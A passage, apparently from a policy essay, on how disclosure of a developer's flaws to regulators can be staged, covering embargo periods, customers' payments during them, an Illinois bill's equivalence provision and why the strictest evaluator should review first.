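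This kind of staging separates defenders from attackers, while the theorem's sender separates lenient evaluators from strict ones. A rule can allow the first kind of separation without allowing the second. For example, it could let a developer withhold the technical details of a flaw from the public for a fixed period but require it to tell every relevant regulator at the same time. Customers would still decide without the information. A customer who pays evenly over six months would have paid about half by the end of a 90-day embargo, so the developer would keep about half of its gain from staging even if the customer could then cancel. A right to a refund would remove more of that gain.

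The other argument for staging is that evaluators have limited staff. If a developer files everything with every agency at once, several small agencies have to read the same long file in the same month. Reviewing in turn lets a later agency build on an earlier one's work. The engrossed Illinois text would similarly let a developer comply by meeting federal requirements that the state has designated as equivalent, including an equivalent audit.

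Relying on another evaluator works best when both ask the same question and the first applies a standard at least as strict as the second's. The lenient medicine agency could safely copy the strict agency's approvals, but not the other way around. The strictest evaluator should therefore review first, which is the reverse of the order the sender would choose. This saves work without giving the sender his advantage.
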